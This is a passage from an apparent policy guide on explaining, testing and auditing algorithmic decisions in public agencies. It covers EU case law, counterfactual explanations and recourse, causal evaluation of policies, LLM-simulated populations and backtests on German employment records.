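The Dutch court that ruled against the SyRI legislation in 2020 relied on neither of these rights. SyRI combined up to 17 categories of data, including work, benefits, taxes, housing and debts, to find people with a raised risk of committing fraud. Authorities used it in particular neighbourhoods, and a match produced a risk report that could lead to an investigation. Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two authors sued the state.

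The District Court of The Hague accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, because it did not strike a fair balance. The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret and did not automatically tell people about a risk report, so neither they nor the judges could check how the system worked or whether it discriminated. The court considered that a risk report had a significant effect on a person's private life, even though the report imposed no penalty. It did not decide whether the report was also an automated decision under the GDPR.

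The CJEU took up that last question in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A woman had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA gave her a negative score. When she asked for details, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the elements behind the score as a trade secret, according to *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* by the barristers' chambers Cloisters.

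SCHUFA did not grant or refuse loans itself, but the Court ruled that its score is an automated decision when whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it, in the words of the law firm A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision-making under the GDPR*. A case note, *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, explains that the Court did not treat the score as mere preparation because a low score led the bank to refuse in almost all cases, and because the score would otherwise escape the GDPR's safeguards.

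The same reasoning probably applies inside a public authority. If officers refuse nearly everyone with a poor score, the score may legally count as the decision, even when an officer signs the letter. Article 22 forbids such decisions in principle, and a benefits agency would normally need a law that authorises them and protects the people concerned. During a pilot, an auditor can count how often officers depart from the model's result. If they do so in only 3 of 1,000 cases, the agency should not rely on an officer's signature to avoid Article 22.

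The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet then gave her information that showed very good credit standing, and told her only that it had weighted certain data about her equally. An Austrian court found this inadequate, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, thought Dun & Bradstreet had done enough.

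An expert appointed by a second Austrian court wanted the company to disclose the customer's data, the formula, the value it assigned her on each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The company would also have had to list other scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the information.

The CJEU held that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must be given even when the system is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough by itself, because few people could understand it.

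The Court added that the Austrian judges could find it sufficient to tell the customer the extent to which different data would have led to a different result. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), also says that this "could" be appropriate. An agency may therefore explain a result in this way, but the judgment does not require it to do so or guarantee that such an explanation will always be enough.

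A company or authority that wants to protect trade secrets or other people's data must show the material to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the interests in that case. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access when trade secrets were at stake. After this ruling, a benefits agency cannot answer an applicant simply by saying that its vendor considers the model confidential.

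### The nearest change that alters the result

A counterfactual explanation identifies changes to a person's data that would have changed the model's result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without needing to know how the model works internally.

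Suppose a benefits agency calculates a score for each file and flags it when the score is at least 1:

score = 0.5 × missed appointments + 0.2 × address changes − 0.1 × payslips supplied

An applicant has missed 2 appointments, changed address 3 times and supplied 4 payslips. Her score is 1.0 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 1.2, so the model flags her file. Three more payslips would lower her score to 0.9, so the agency could write to her: "If you had supplied seven payslips instead of four, the system would not have selected your file."

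For a model with hundreds of inputs, a program has to search for such a statement. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell let it look for an altered file x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real file, f is the model, y′ is the result the person wants and d measures how far the altered file is from the real one. The first term penalises missing the desired result and the second penalises large changes. The program raises the weight λ until the result is close enough to y′.

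Suppose the desired score is 0.9 and three extra payslips count as a distance of 0.75. With λ = 1, leaving the file alone gives a loss of (1.2 − 0.9)² = 0.09, so the program would change nothing and the file would stay flagged. With λ = 100, leaving it alone gives a loss of 9, while adding the three payslips still gives 0.75. The squared term also penalises scores that fall well below the target, which makes little sense when the aim is only to avoid a flag. A developer can instead require a score below 1 and minimise the distance alone.

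The distance has to compare appointments with payslips. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell add up the changes after dividing each by the feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how much that feature typically varies between people:

d(x, x′) = sum over all features of |change in the feature| ÷ its median absolute deviation

Suppose this deviation is 1 for missed appointments, 1 for address changes and 4 for payslips.

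| Change to the file | New score | Distance if every unit counts as 1 | Distance adjusted for typical variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missed appointment fewer | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Two address changes fewer | 0.8 | 2 | 2 |
| One address change fewer and one payslip more | 0.9 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Three payslips more | 0.9 | 3 | 0.75 |

By the simple count, the nearest change is one fewer missed appointment. After the adjustment, it is three more payslips. The model and the applicant are the same in both cases, so whoever chooses the distance measure influences what the agency tells her.

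Adding up the changes also tends to produce explanations that involve few features, whereas straight-line distance spreads the change over every feature. In this example, the result would be about 0.33 fewer missed appointments, 0.13 fewer address changes and 0.07 more payslips, which nobody could act on.

### Changes that a person can make

The applicant cannot change the fact that she missed an appointment last year. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) defines recourse as a person's ability to change a model's result by changing things under their control. For linear models such as the payslip formula, the paper's method finds the easiest feasible change or proves that there is none. The developer first has to specify which features can change, in which direction and within what limits. For example, a person's age and number of past address changes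 can only increase.

An impossible change can still help someone contest the result. If the agency cancelled one of the appointments but recorded it as missed, correcting the record would cut the score to 0.7. The applicant will look for that mistake only if the agency tells her that missed appointments mattered. A good letter would therefore list the recorded facts she should check separately from the steps she can still take.

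The search also treats features as independent, but changing one often changes another. If the applicant already has three more payslips, she can send them without changing anything else. But if she has to take a job with irregular shifts to get them, she may miss another appointment. Her score would then be 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, higher than before she followed the advice.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse: From Counterfactual Explanations to Interventions* that explanations should recommend actions and account for how those actions affect other features. This can make a recommendation easier to follow, because a single action may improve several features. But predicting these effects requires a causal model, and an agency rarely knows how work, housing and appointments affect each other. Until it does, it should recommend only steps with few side effects, such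 as supplying a document, and present other changes as a description of how the model behaves.

A counterfactual explanation describes only what the model's output would have been with different inputs. It does not predict how the applicant's life would go under a different decision, or give the legal reason for a decision. Clearing the flag would not show that she was entitled to the benefit, and an agency that refuses it must still say which condition she failed to meet.

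An explanation of a household's rank also depends on the other households in the ranking. The city could calculate which facts would have moved household 101 into the first 100 places, but if the other 2,999 households change, the same facts might put it in place 140 next month. The city should therefore say that the explanation applies only to the past allocation.

### What an auditor should test

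An auditor can easily check whether a counterfactual explanation matches the model by running the altered file through the version that produced the original result. In the payslip example, seven payslips must clear the flag and six must not, because six give a score of exactly 1.0, which is still flagged. A program that treats 1.0 as clear would wrongly tell the applicant that six are enough. The test has to cover the whole system, including any rules that staff or software apply after the score. The customer in the Dun & Bradstreet case received information that contradicted the assessment used to refuse her, and this test would have caught the contradiction.

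The auditor should then count how many flagged people have a feasible way to change the result. Someone with 3 missed appointments, 3 address changes and no payslips scores 2.1 and would need twelve payslips to change the result. If the agency accepts only the latest six, the score cannot fall below 1.5. The agency should know before launch how many applicants are in this position, because a letter listing what they could have done differently will not help them.

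**Stability.** Suppose the agency retrains the model while the applicant is collecting her payslips, and the weight on each payslip falls from 0.1 to 0.08. With seven payslips her score is now 1.6 − 0.56 = 1.04, so the model flags her again even though she did what the letter suggested. An auditor can test last year's explanations on this year's model and count how many still work. The agency could recommend eight payslips to leave a margin, but then every applicant would have to collect an extra one. Honouring its letters for a fixed period, such as six months, would be fairer.

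Small differences between files can also change the advice. If two applicants' files differ only by an address change two years ago, but one applicant is advised to send payslips and the other to change her working hours, the search has probably found different solutions more or less by accident. Repeating the search on slightly altered files will show how often this happens.

The effort needed to act on an explanation can differ between groups even when their error rates are equal. An office worker may need five minutes to download three payslips, whereas a cleaner paid by several households may have to ask each of them for proof, and a self-employed applicant has no payslips at all. Counting payslips would miss these differences, so the agency should ask people from each group how long the step takes and what it costs. The average must not leave out people with no feasible change. Suppose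 60 of 100 flagged people in one group have none, and the other 40 need two payslips each. Averaging only those 40 would make the group look better off than one in which everybody needs three.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, proposes that people who are alike in every respect relevant to the task should receive the same explanations whatever their protected group. Popoola and Sheppard point out that a model can pass the usual fairness measures and still fail this test. For example, a complex model might in effect halve the weight of payslips for one group. The file with 2 missed appointments, 3 address changes and 4 payslips would then score 1.4 in that group, and the applicant would need nine more payslips instead of three.

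An agency can manipulate a counterfactual explanation by choosing which change to report, since several changes usually clear the same flag. If the model also used nationality, a different nationality might clear the flag as well. The agency could truthfully tell the applicant that sending payslips would clear it and never mention nationality. A filter that removes changes people cannot realistically make would leave out nationality automatically. An auditor should therefore request every change to a single feature that alters the result, including those the agency would never put in a letter.

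A developer can also build the deception into the model. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues trained models whose explanations made the effort needed to change a result look similar across groups. When a person's file was altered slightly in a way the developer knew, the search found a much easier way to change the result. The developer could use this alteration only for a favoured group. Repeating the search from slightly altered files therefore tests for manipulation as well as stability.

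Popoola and Sheppard go further and argue that explanations calculated from outside a model can never certify that its reasoning is fair, because certifying this depends on causal assumptions that the data alone cannot confirm. This is a good reason not to accept a vendor's sample of reassuring explanations as proof of fairness. An auditor with access to the system can still check whether each statement to an applicant is true.

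### Feature attributions and readable models

Many commercial tools instead produce feature attributions, which divide a score among the input features. The best-known method, SHAP, is based on a game theory formula for sharing the gains of cooperation. It adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the expected score, and averages these changes over every possible order. If the score is a weighted sum of independent features, each feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average.

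Suppose the average applicant has 1 missed appointment, 1 address change and 6 payslips, which gives a score of 0.1. The flagged applicant's score is 1.1 higher:

| Feature | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Missed appointments | 0.5 × (2 − 1) | 0.5 |
| Address changes | 0.2 × (3 − 1) | 0.4 |
| Payslips | −0.1 × (4 − 6) | 0.2 |

The payslips contribute least, but they are the only thing she can still change. The attribution helps an officer see why the score is high and helps the applicant decide which record to check first, but it does not show her what would clear the flag. The attribution also depends on the comparison group. If the average applicant had supplied only four payslips, hers would contribute nothing. Attributions can also mislead auditors. Popoola and Sheppard cite experiments in which researchers built discriminatory models that SHAP and a similar tool, LIME,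 made look fair.

The payslip formula hardly needs either method, because anyone can check it by hand. Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* that separate explanations of a complex model are often unfaithful to it, and that a readable model is often about as accurate on well-structured data. Administrative records are mostly well structured, so an authority should ask the developer to build a readable model alongside the complex one and report how many more errors the readable model makes. Finding only 5 more irregular files in 1,000 checks would not justify using a complex model whose results nobody can follow.

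A readable model can still be unfair. The weight on address changes, for instance, would count against people in temporary housing, though a councillor or claimant could see it and object. Publishing the formula does not fully satisfy the GDPR either, since most people would still need a sentence or two about their own case. Finding out whether such explanations also help officials make better decisions requires experiments with people.

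### Do explanations help people cheat?

Authorities often object that explanations would teach people to get around a fraud model. The Dutch government kept SyRI's indicators secret because, it said, people could adapt their behaviour. In the payslip example, someone who learns that three more payslips would clear the flag could forge them. Applicants could also work out the weights by comparing their letters, so keeping the formula secret would not be enough.

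The objection is serious for indicators that are easy to fake and that nobody verifies. But these are poor indicators even when kept secret, because experienced fraudsters can learn them by trial and error while honest applicants cannot. If the agency checks payslips against employers' tax records, forged ones will not work, and genuine ones give it better information about the applicant's income. Address changes in a municipal register are also harder to fake. Checking a random sample of unflagged files would give every applicant some chance of being investigated, however well they knew the model.

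An agency can delay explaining a flag until its officers have secured the evidence, provided it gives the explanation before it stops the payment or while the applicant can still object effectively. Detecting organised fraud may justify more secrecy than finding mistakes in ordinary applications. Article 86 of the AI Act allows exceptions to the right to an explanation in EU or national law, and Article 23 of the GDPR lets legislatures restrict the right of access if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and preserves the essence of people's rights.

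An agency can withhold a sensitive indicator from applicants and still show it to an independent auditor or a judge, so the reasons for withholding it don't justify hiding the model from everyone.

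## Predictions of what a policy would do: how to test and explain them

An employment service with money for a training course needs to know how many more people will find work if it trains them. An explanation of a model's score does not show this. A model can accurately predict who will find work and still be wrong about whether the course helps, because the people the service sends on a course usually differ from those it doesn't.

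### Potential outcomes and a course that does nothing

Statisticians describe this problem with two potential outcomes for each job seeker. Y(1) is whether she has a job in a year if she takes the course, and Y(0) is whether she has one if she does not. The effect of the course on her is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes, so nobody can check the effect on one person the way an officer can check one benefit application. A model can at best estimate average effects for groups, and it usually needs three assumptions to do so.

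The action must be well defined, so "training" cannot mean a two-day CV-writing course for one person and a year of welding lessons for another. One person's training also must not change anyone else's chances. That assumption is doubtful in a large programme where 500 new welders compete for 50 vacancies.

There must also be no unmeasured cause of both treatment and outcome, an assumption statisticians call unconfoundedness. If caseworkers chose motivated people for the course, and motivated people find jobs more easily anyway, the records have to include motivation.

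The last assumption, overlap, is that people of every type appear both among those who took the course and among those who did not. If everyone under 25 took the course, the records cannot show how people under 25 fare without it.

Suppose the course has no effect. With or without it, 70% of job seekers who are easy to place find work, as do 30% of those who are hard to place. Caseworkers tend to pick people who are easy to place.

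| | Trainees | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to place | 75% | 25% |
| Hard to place | 25% | 75% |
| Find work | 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60% | 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40% |

In the records, trainees find work 20 percentage points more often than others, even though the course has no effect. A model trained on these records would predict that 60% of trainees and 40% of others find work, and it would pass an accuracy test on fresh records because they contain the same selection. With 5,000 trainees and 5,000 others, 5,000 people find work. If the ministry then trained all 10,000, the model would forecast that 6,000 would find work, but the actual number would still be 5,000.

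Comparing trainees with others of the same type gives the right answer, zero, if the records show who was easy to place. If the caseworkers judged this in an interview and did not record their judgment, collecting more records of the same kind will not help.

Sometimes the result is absurd enough to expose the error. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) describes a model of how patients respond to health campaigns. Removing all future exposure to the campaign raised the predicted conversion rate from 31% to 89%. The model's developers attributed this to selection in the data. A smaller error, such as a false gain of 20 points from a training course, would look believable.

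### Testing the estimated effect

A randomised trial is the best benchmark, because chance alone decides who gets the course. The tester replaces the trial's untrained group with ordinary records and checks whether the model still recovers the trial's result. The economist Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 with an American job programme for people with very poor prospects, such as former drug addicts and school dropouts, and found that the methods of the time mostly failed to recover the result.

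*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) repeated the exercise with modern methods. In a widely used subset of the data on men, the trial showed a gain of $1,794 in 1978 earnings. A simple comparison with men from a national survey showed a loss of $8,497, because the men in the survey were already much better off. After adjustment for ten characteristics, every method showed a gain, and several estimates were close to the trial result. With a second survey, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420.

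Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test, which estimates the effect on something that the action cannot have changed. The men's 1975 earnings came before the training, so the true effect on them was zero, but every method found a large negative effect with both surveys. Luck therefore probably contributed considerably to the first survey's close match for 1978. A placebo test needs no trial, and an auditor can run one on almost any model that has data from before the policy. Passing is encouraging but does not prove that the estimate is right, since a hidden cause may have started to matter later.

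To check overlap, an auditor can estimate each person's probability of getting the course and see whether trained and untrained people have similar probabilities. In the first survey, Imbens and Xu dropped 21 of the 185 trained men because they lacked comparable untrained men, and matched the other 164 one to one with untrained men. Dropping 99% of the untrained men would increase the standard error by only about 30% in the best case. However, the result then applies only to the kinds of people who remain, and the agency has to say so.

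Trimming also made the methods agree more closely, but methods can agree and still be wrong. In the trimmed version of the second survey, all the estimates were negative while the trial showed a gain of $306, although the samples were too small to rule out chance. A vendor who reports that five methods give the same answer has shown only that the choice of method matters little.

The estimates for subgroups were less accurate than the averages. Using the trial data, Imbens and Xu estimated effects between −$236 and $3,817 for different kinds of men. With the full first survey, the estimates ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, and more than a quarter were negative, even though the average was nearly correct. An agency that picked trainees by these estimates could have turned away many people the course would have helped. An audit should compare effects and errors group by group, because overestimating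 the benefit for men by five points and underestimating it for women by five can cancel out in the average.

Without a trial, an auditor can still ask how strong a hidden cause would have to be to produce the whole result. In a simple case like the training example, the calculation is:

false gain = (share of trainees with the trait − share of others with it) × (job rate with the trait − job rate without it)

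For the useless course this is (0.75 − 0.25) × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.20. Suppose a vendor reports a gain of 5 points after adjusting for age, education and work history. Motivation could explain the whole gain if it were 25 points more common among trainees and raised the chance of a job by 20 points. Experienced caseworkers will have a view on whether that is plausible. If motivation had the same effect but were only 5 points more common among trainees, it would explain one of the five points.

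A ministry can seldom run a trial of a national reform, but it can test a model on an earlier reform. To test a simulation of shorter unemployment benefits, the developers would give it only data from before a previous cut, then compare its prediction with what happened. The economy may have changed at the same time, so they also need a comparison with regions or age groups that the cut did not affect. Because the developers know how the earlier cut turned out, they may have adjusted the model to fit it. An auditor should therefore choose a reform that was not used in development, and treat a single accurate prediction as limited evidence.

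### Risk models trained on altered outcomes

Opening a benefit file does not change whether the application was irregular when it arrived, but giving a family a flat does change whether it becomes homeless. A model trained on all past households could therefore learn that families like those given flats are unlikely to become homeless, and rank the next such family too low.

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) found this problem in more than 30,000 calls to the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide after each call whether to investigate the family. One model was trained on all the calls to predict whether another call about the family would follow within six months. A second was trained only on calls that staff had not investigated, so it estimated the risk without an investigation.

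The first model scored better on the usual test against recorded outcomes. But it underestimated the risk for families whom investigation and services had helped. If each model selected half of the calls, the first would miss nearly half of the cases in which the authorities later removed a child from home, and the second would miss 27%.

To test the second model fairly, we have to estimate what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation. Coston and colleagues give more weight to uninvestigated calls of a kind that staff usually investigated. If staff investigated 80% of such calls, each of the remaining 20% counts five times. They combine these weights with a predicted outcome for every call, so that the estimate is close to the truth in large samples if either the weights or the predictions are right. The method still works only if the county's records contain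 everything that influenced both the staff's decisions and the risk, and nobody can verify that from the records.

The same problem distorts fairness measures, as Coston and colleagues illustrate with a school that offers tutoring. Suppose 40 of 100 boys and 40 of 100 girls would fail an exam without a tutor, and a model flags exactly those pupils. The sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Twenty of the flagged boys get a tutor, and all twenty pass.

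| | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Failed, according to the records | 20 | 40 |
| Flagged but passed | 20 | 0 |
| False positive rate, using the records | 20 ÷ 80 = 25% | 0 ÷ 60 = 0% |
| False positive rate, using results without tutoring | 0% | 0% |

An auditor using the recorded outcomes would conclude that a perfect model treats boys unfairly. Adjusting the model to remove this apparent unfairness can increase its errors and make them unequal. In a simulation with 100,000 cases, Coston and colleagues started with a model whose errors were equal in two groups when measured against the outcomes people would have had without help, then applied a standard method for equalising errors on recorded outcomes. A score-based version of the false negative rate rose from 0.50 in both groups to 0.58 in the group that had received more help in the past and 0.64 in the group that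 had received less.

They also prove that equality on recorded outcomes implies equality on outcomes without help only under a strict balance condition, which is unlikely to hold if staff helped equally needy people from different groups at different rates. When a flag leads to help, an agency should therefore measure false negatives among people who would have had the bad outcome *without* help.

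Fairness measures that trace causes also depend on which causes are assumed. In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) planted direct sex discrimination in artificial credit data. They then measured the share of decisions that would change if sex changed along forbidden causal paths. The share was 43% when their causal diagram included the direct path from sex to the outcome, and 1.2% when it did not. An auditor given such a figure should ask who drew the diagram and recalculate the figure with the disputed paths added.

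### Is predicted risk enough to decide whom to help?

Many agencies rank people by risk without estimating who would benefit. Ranking by risk is easier because it requires only old records, not a trial. Risk is also the right thing to predict if the aim is to reach those who would otherwise fare worst.

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, studied this aim with a mathematical model and records of hundreds of thousands of German job seekers. They measured what share of the people most at risk a service reaches, and assumed that offering help to someone who doesn't need it does no harm. Most current systems explain about 20% of the variation in outcomes. At that level, under the mathematical model's assumptions, a service that slightly increases its capacity usually reaches at least as many of the people most at risk as it would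 with an equal increase in the percentage of variation explained. Depending on the costs, an employment office may do better to hire caseworkers than to buy a better predictive model. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) adds that employment services already have large datasets, so improving their predictions typically means collecting more information about each job seeker, which also reduces job seekers' privacy.

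The objection is that the available help may not work for the people at greatest risk. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed an experiment with more than 53,000 New York college students, some of whom received reminders to renew their applications for financial aid. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who applied early from 37% to 43%. Targeting the students least likely to apply did very poorly, because reminders worked best for students with a middling likelihood of applying. Sending reminders to the best-chosen half of students would have achieved about 75% of the gain from reminding everyone, compared with about 50% for a random half.

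In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) found a similar conflict in a cash transfer programme in Kenya. In the working paper, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) split 4,749 households in half twice, once by predicted poverty and once by predicted benefit. The poorer half consumed 45% less than the half predicted to benefit most, but the transfers increased consumption 64% more in the half predicted to benefit most. In the 2025 version, they conclude that targeting by poverty alone is unattractive unless the planner has extremely redistributive preferences.

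Risk-based decisions can do harm even as the model's accuracy improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that reserves palliative radiotherapy for patients with the longest expected survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter expected survival, so they lose the treatment, although their tumours respond to it better. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model then separates long from short survival more clearly than before. An employment service that gave courses only to people with good prospects could make the same mistake, and the result would look like a success in routine monitoring of accuracy.

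But estimating benefits is difficult in practice. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) compared both approaches on data from five randomised trials of programmes including job training, smaller school classes and grants to very poor families. With the data available, targeting by estimated benefit was clearly better in only one trial, the one on class sizes. When Sharma and Wilder gave the model part of the outcomes in advance, to imitate very good estimates, targeting by benefit did better in all five, and it usually still did when they introduced considerable bias. No agency can see outcomes in advance, so this result shows only the potential value of better data.

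Risk is a sound basis for allocating help when people have a claim to it because of their need, as with emergency shelter, or when everyone benefits about equally. It is a weak basis for allocating courses and reminders, which are meant to change a result. An agency with too few places on a course could allocate some by lottery among people near the cut-off, where the ranking is nearly arbitrary. Each round would then be a small trial of whether the course works for people near the cut-off.

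### Simulated populations

Because trials of national policies are rare, researchers have begun to simulate the public with language models, the programs behind chatbots. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) argues that ordinary statistical models extrapolate poorly to new policies, and that older simulations of individuals require someone to write every decision rule by hand. A language model can instead answer as thousands of different people, such as a 39-year-old graduate with conservative views.

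Developers often validate such simulations by checking how realistic they look. *PolicySim* (2026), which simulates interventions on social media, partly relies on comparing its artificial posts with real Twitter posts and its opinion trends with real ones. Realism is not enough, because a simulation of the useless training course could reproduce the 60% and 40% perfectly and still be wrong about the course's effect.

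Li and Ji (2026) tested this in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, using an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Three language models answered in place of each participant. The table gives average errors on a scale of 0 to 100.

| | Language models | Regressions fitted to human answers |
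|---|---|---|
| Error in a person's answer | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 |
| Error in the effect of a message | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models were almost as good at imitating people, but their errors in estimating effects were twice as large. Across countries, realism and accuracy about effects were barely related, with a correlation of 0.10. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers made the effect estimates worse in eight of nine comparisons. For one model, the error in the estimated effect on actual behaviour, which the experiment measured by effort to get trees planted, rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

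Part of the reason is that the simulated people were too consistent. Belief in climate change and action on it had a correlation of only 0.11 among real participants, but between 0.39 and 0.75 in the simulated answers from the model that Li and Ji report in detail. A ministry that relied on such a simulation might expect an information campaign to change people's behaviour when it changes only their stated beliefs.

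Li and Ji used three small models that are now well behind the best, and studied only climate topics. Newer models may do much better, but a ministry would have to show this by testing how well they predict effects.

Other evidence is more favourable. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) predicted the results of 276 economics experiments with 78% accuracy. Predictions were less reliable on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which matter a great deal in public policy. The experiments came from well-known publications, so the models may have encountered some of the results in training. Testing models on experiments that finished after their training would rule this out.

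*SocioVerse2* (2026) tests its simulations against historical records. It compares a simulation of Chinese drug procurement with the outcomes of several bidding rounds, and a second simulation with the pattern of segregation in 781 Chicago census tracts. The procurement test is closer to what a ministry needs, because it involves the results of an actual policy. Reproducing where people live now is weaker evidence that a simulation can predict what a new housing rule would do.

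Simulations can be useful without forecasting anything. In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), emergency planners used them to improve volunteer training and evacuation procedures. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that simulations should not inform consequential decisions unless the people simulated take part and someone is accountable for the result. It also warns against treating simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical outputs. Benefit claimants who take part could also point out where their simulated counterparts behave implausibly.

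### What an explanation of a what-if prediction must contain

"The reform will reduce unemployment by 0.3 points" is an inadequate explanation because it omits the baseline. Unemployment may be 0.3 points lower than it is today, or 0.3 points lower than it would be in two years without the reform. The table uses invented figures to show what a ministry could publish about shortening unemployment benefits.

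| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Alternative compared | Unemployment in two years with a limit of 18 months, compared with keeping 24 months and all other rules |
| Assumptions | People respond as they did to the last cut, and employers have as many vacancies as now |
| Supporting data | 40,000 claims from before and after a cut from 30 to 24 months |
| Range of uncertainty | Between 0.1 and 0.5 points lower, or up to 0.2 points higher if vacancies fall by a fifth |
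| Extrapolation | No past limit was below 24 months, and the data include few people over 60 |

The range has to cover doubts about the assumptions as well as sampling error. In the training example, with 5,000 people in each group, a standard 95% interval for the gain would run from about 18 to 22 points although the true gain is zero, so publishing only that interval would make the wrong estimate more convincing.

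Technical names can mislead. *Predictive estimation of economic outcome changes associated with legal frameworks* presents a model with a component called the "Counterfactual Policy Optimizer", but describes its task as prediction, not as identifying causal effects. An auditor should check what the developers claim to have estimated before drawing conclusions from a component's name.

The AI Act's high-risk duties will rarely cover a reform simulation, so a ministry will usually have to choose to publish these details. A caseworker advising one person needs a shorter version. She could say that among people with a similar work history, about 5 more in every 100 found a job after the course than would have without it. She could add that this estimate assumes the records captured how her colleagues chose the trainees, and that nobody knows whether this job seeker would be one of the five.

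## Tests of models on past administrative records

Before a model is used on real applicants, nearly everything a developer can learn about it comes from old records. The developer trains the model on older cases, runs it on later cases whose outcomes the agency already knows, and checks whom it would have selected and how often it would have been right. The developer can then change one thing at a time, such as the target, the training data, the type of model or the cut-off, and see how the selection changes.

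The test cases have to be later than the training cases because a model in use scores people who applied after it was trained. If the developer mixed all the years and split them at random, the model could use what it learned from a recession to "predict" outcomes in the months before it, and the test would overstate its accuracy.

### Job seekers in Germany

Kern, Bach and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, used German employment records to test four types of model for predicting which newly unemployed people would stay unemployed for more than a year. From a 2% sample of the national records, they trained the models on 120,000 spells of unemployment from 2010 to 2015 and tested them on the 89,710 spells from 2016, of which 11,508 lasted more than a year. The models used 157 facts about each person, such as education and past jobs, but not sex or nationality.

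The best model scored a person who became long-term unemployed (for over a year) higher than one who did not about 77% of the time. If the employment service had offered support to the 10% of people with the highest scores, about 37% of those selected would have been people who became long-term unemployed, roughly three times the share in a random draw, but the service would have missed 71% of all such people. Selecting the top 25% would have lowered the share missed to 42% but raised the number of people selected unnecessarily from about 5,600 to 15,800. Overall accuracy at the 10% cut-off was 84.7%, below the 87.2% that flagging nobody would have achieved.

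Kern and colleagues also tried a third rule, which gives support to people in the middle half of the ranking, on the theory that those at the top need too much help and those at the bottom need none. The table shows the differences between groups for the best model, in percentage points.

| Who counts as selected | Women compared with men | Non-Germans compared with Germans |
|---|---|---|
| People who really became long-term unemployed | +1 | −2 |
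| Highest 10% of scores | +3 | −6 |
| Highest 25% of scores | +7 | −12 |
| Middle 50% of scores | −3 | +23 |

The same scores would therefore disadvantage non-Germans under one rule and favour them under another. Replacing the best model with either of the two next best changed the nationality gap by at most four points under any of the three rules, while changing the rule for whom to support changed it by up to 35 points. A ministry that leaves the choice of rule to its developers lets them make the most consequential decision in the project. German law may also affect this choice. Under it, employment support should improve women's chances, so selecting more women than men could be acceptable or even intended.

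The gaps were similar when a model was trained only on data from 2015, although Kern and colleagues had thought it might pick up less old discrimination. It was also nearly as accurate, so an agency could retrain every year on recent data with little loss. However, Kern, Bach and colleagues (2024) report in the journal version that such models can be considerably less accurate for vulnerable groups than they are on average.

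The target is flawed whichever model is used, because a spell of unemployment ends in these records both when someone finds a job and when someone stops coming to the employment office. If non-Germans stop coming more often, the models would underestimate how much help they need.

The German employment service never used these models. It still relies on caseworkers' assessments, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*. Kern and colleagues found no figures on how accurate or fair those assessments are, so their test cannot show whether a model would be an improvement. They expect a model to be more accurate, because statistical models predicted more accurately than caseworkers in the few foreign studies that compared them. An authority could test this by having its officers record their own predictions for a year before it buys a model.

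### Choosing what to predict

The best-known test of a target comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial scores to pick patients with complex needs for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the scores that one widely used program had given to 43,539 white and 6,079 black patients of a large hospital between 2013 and 2015. The program calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims. The researchers also had diagnoses, laboratory results and bills, so they could compare each score with the patient's later costs and health.

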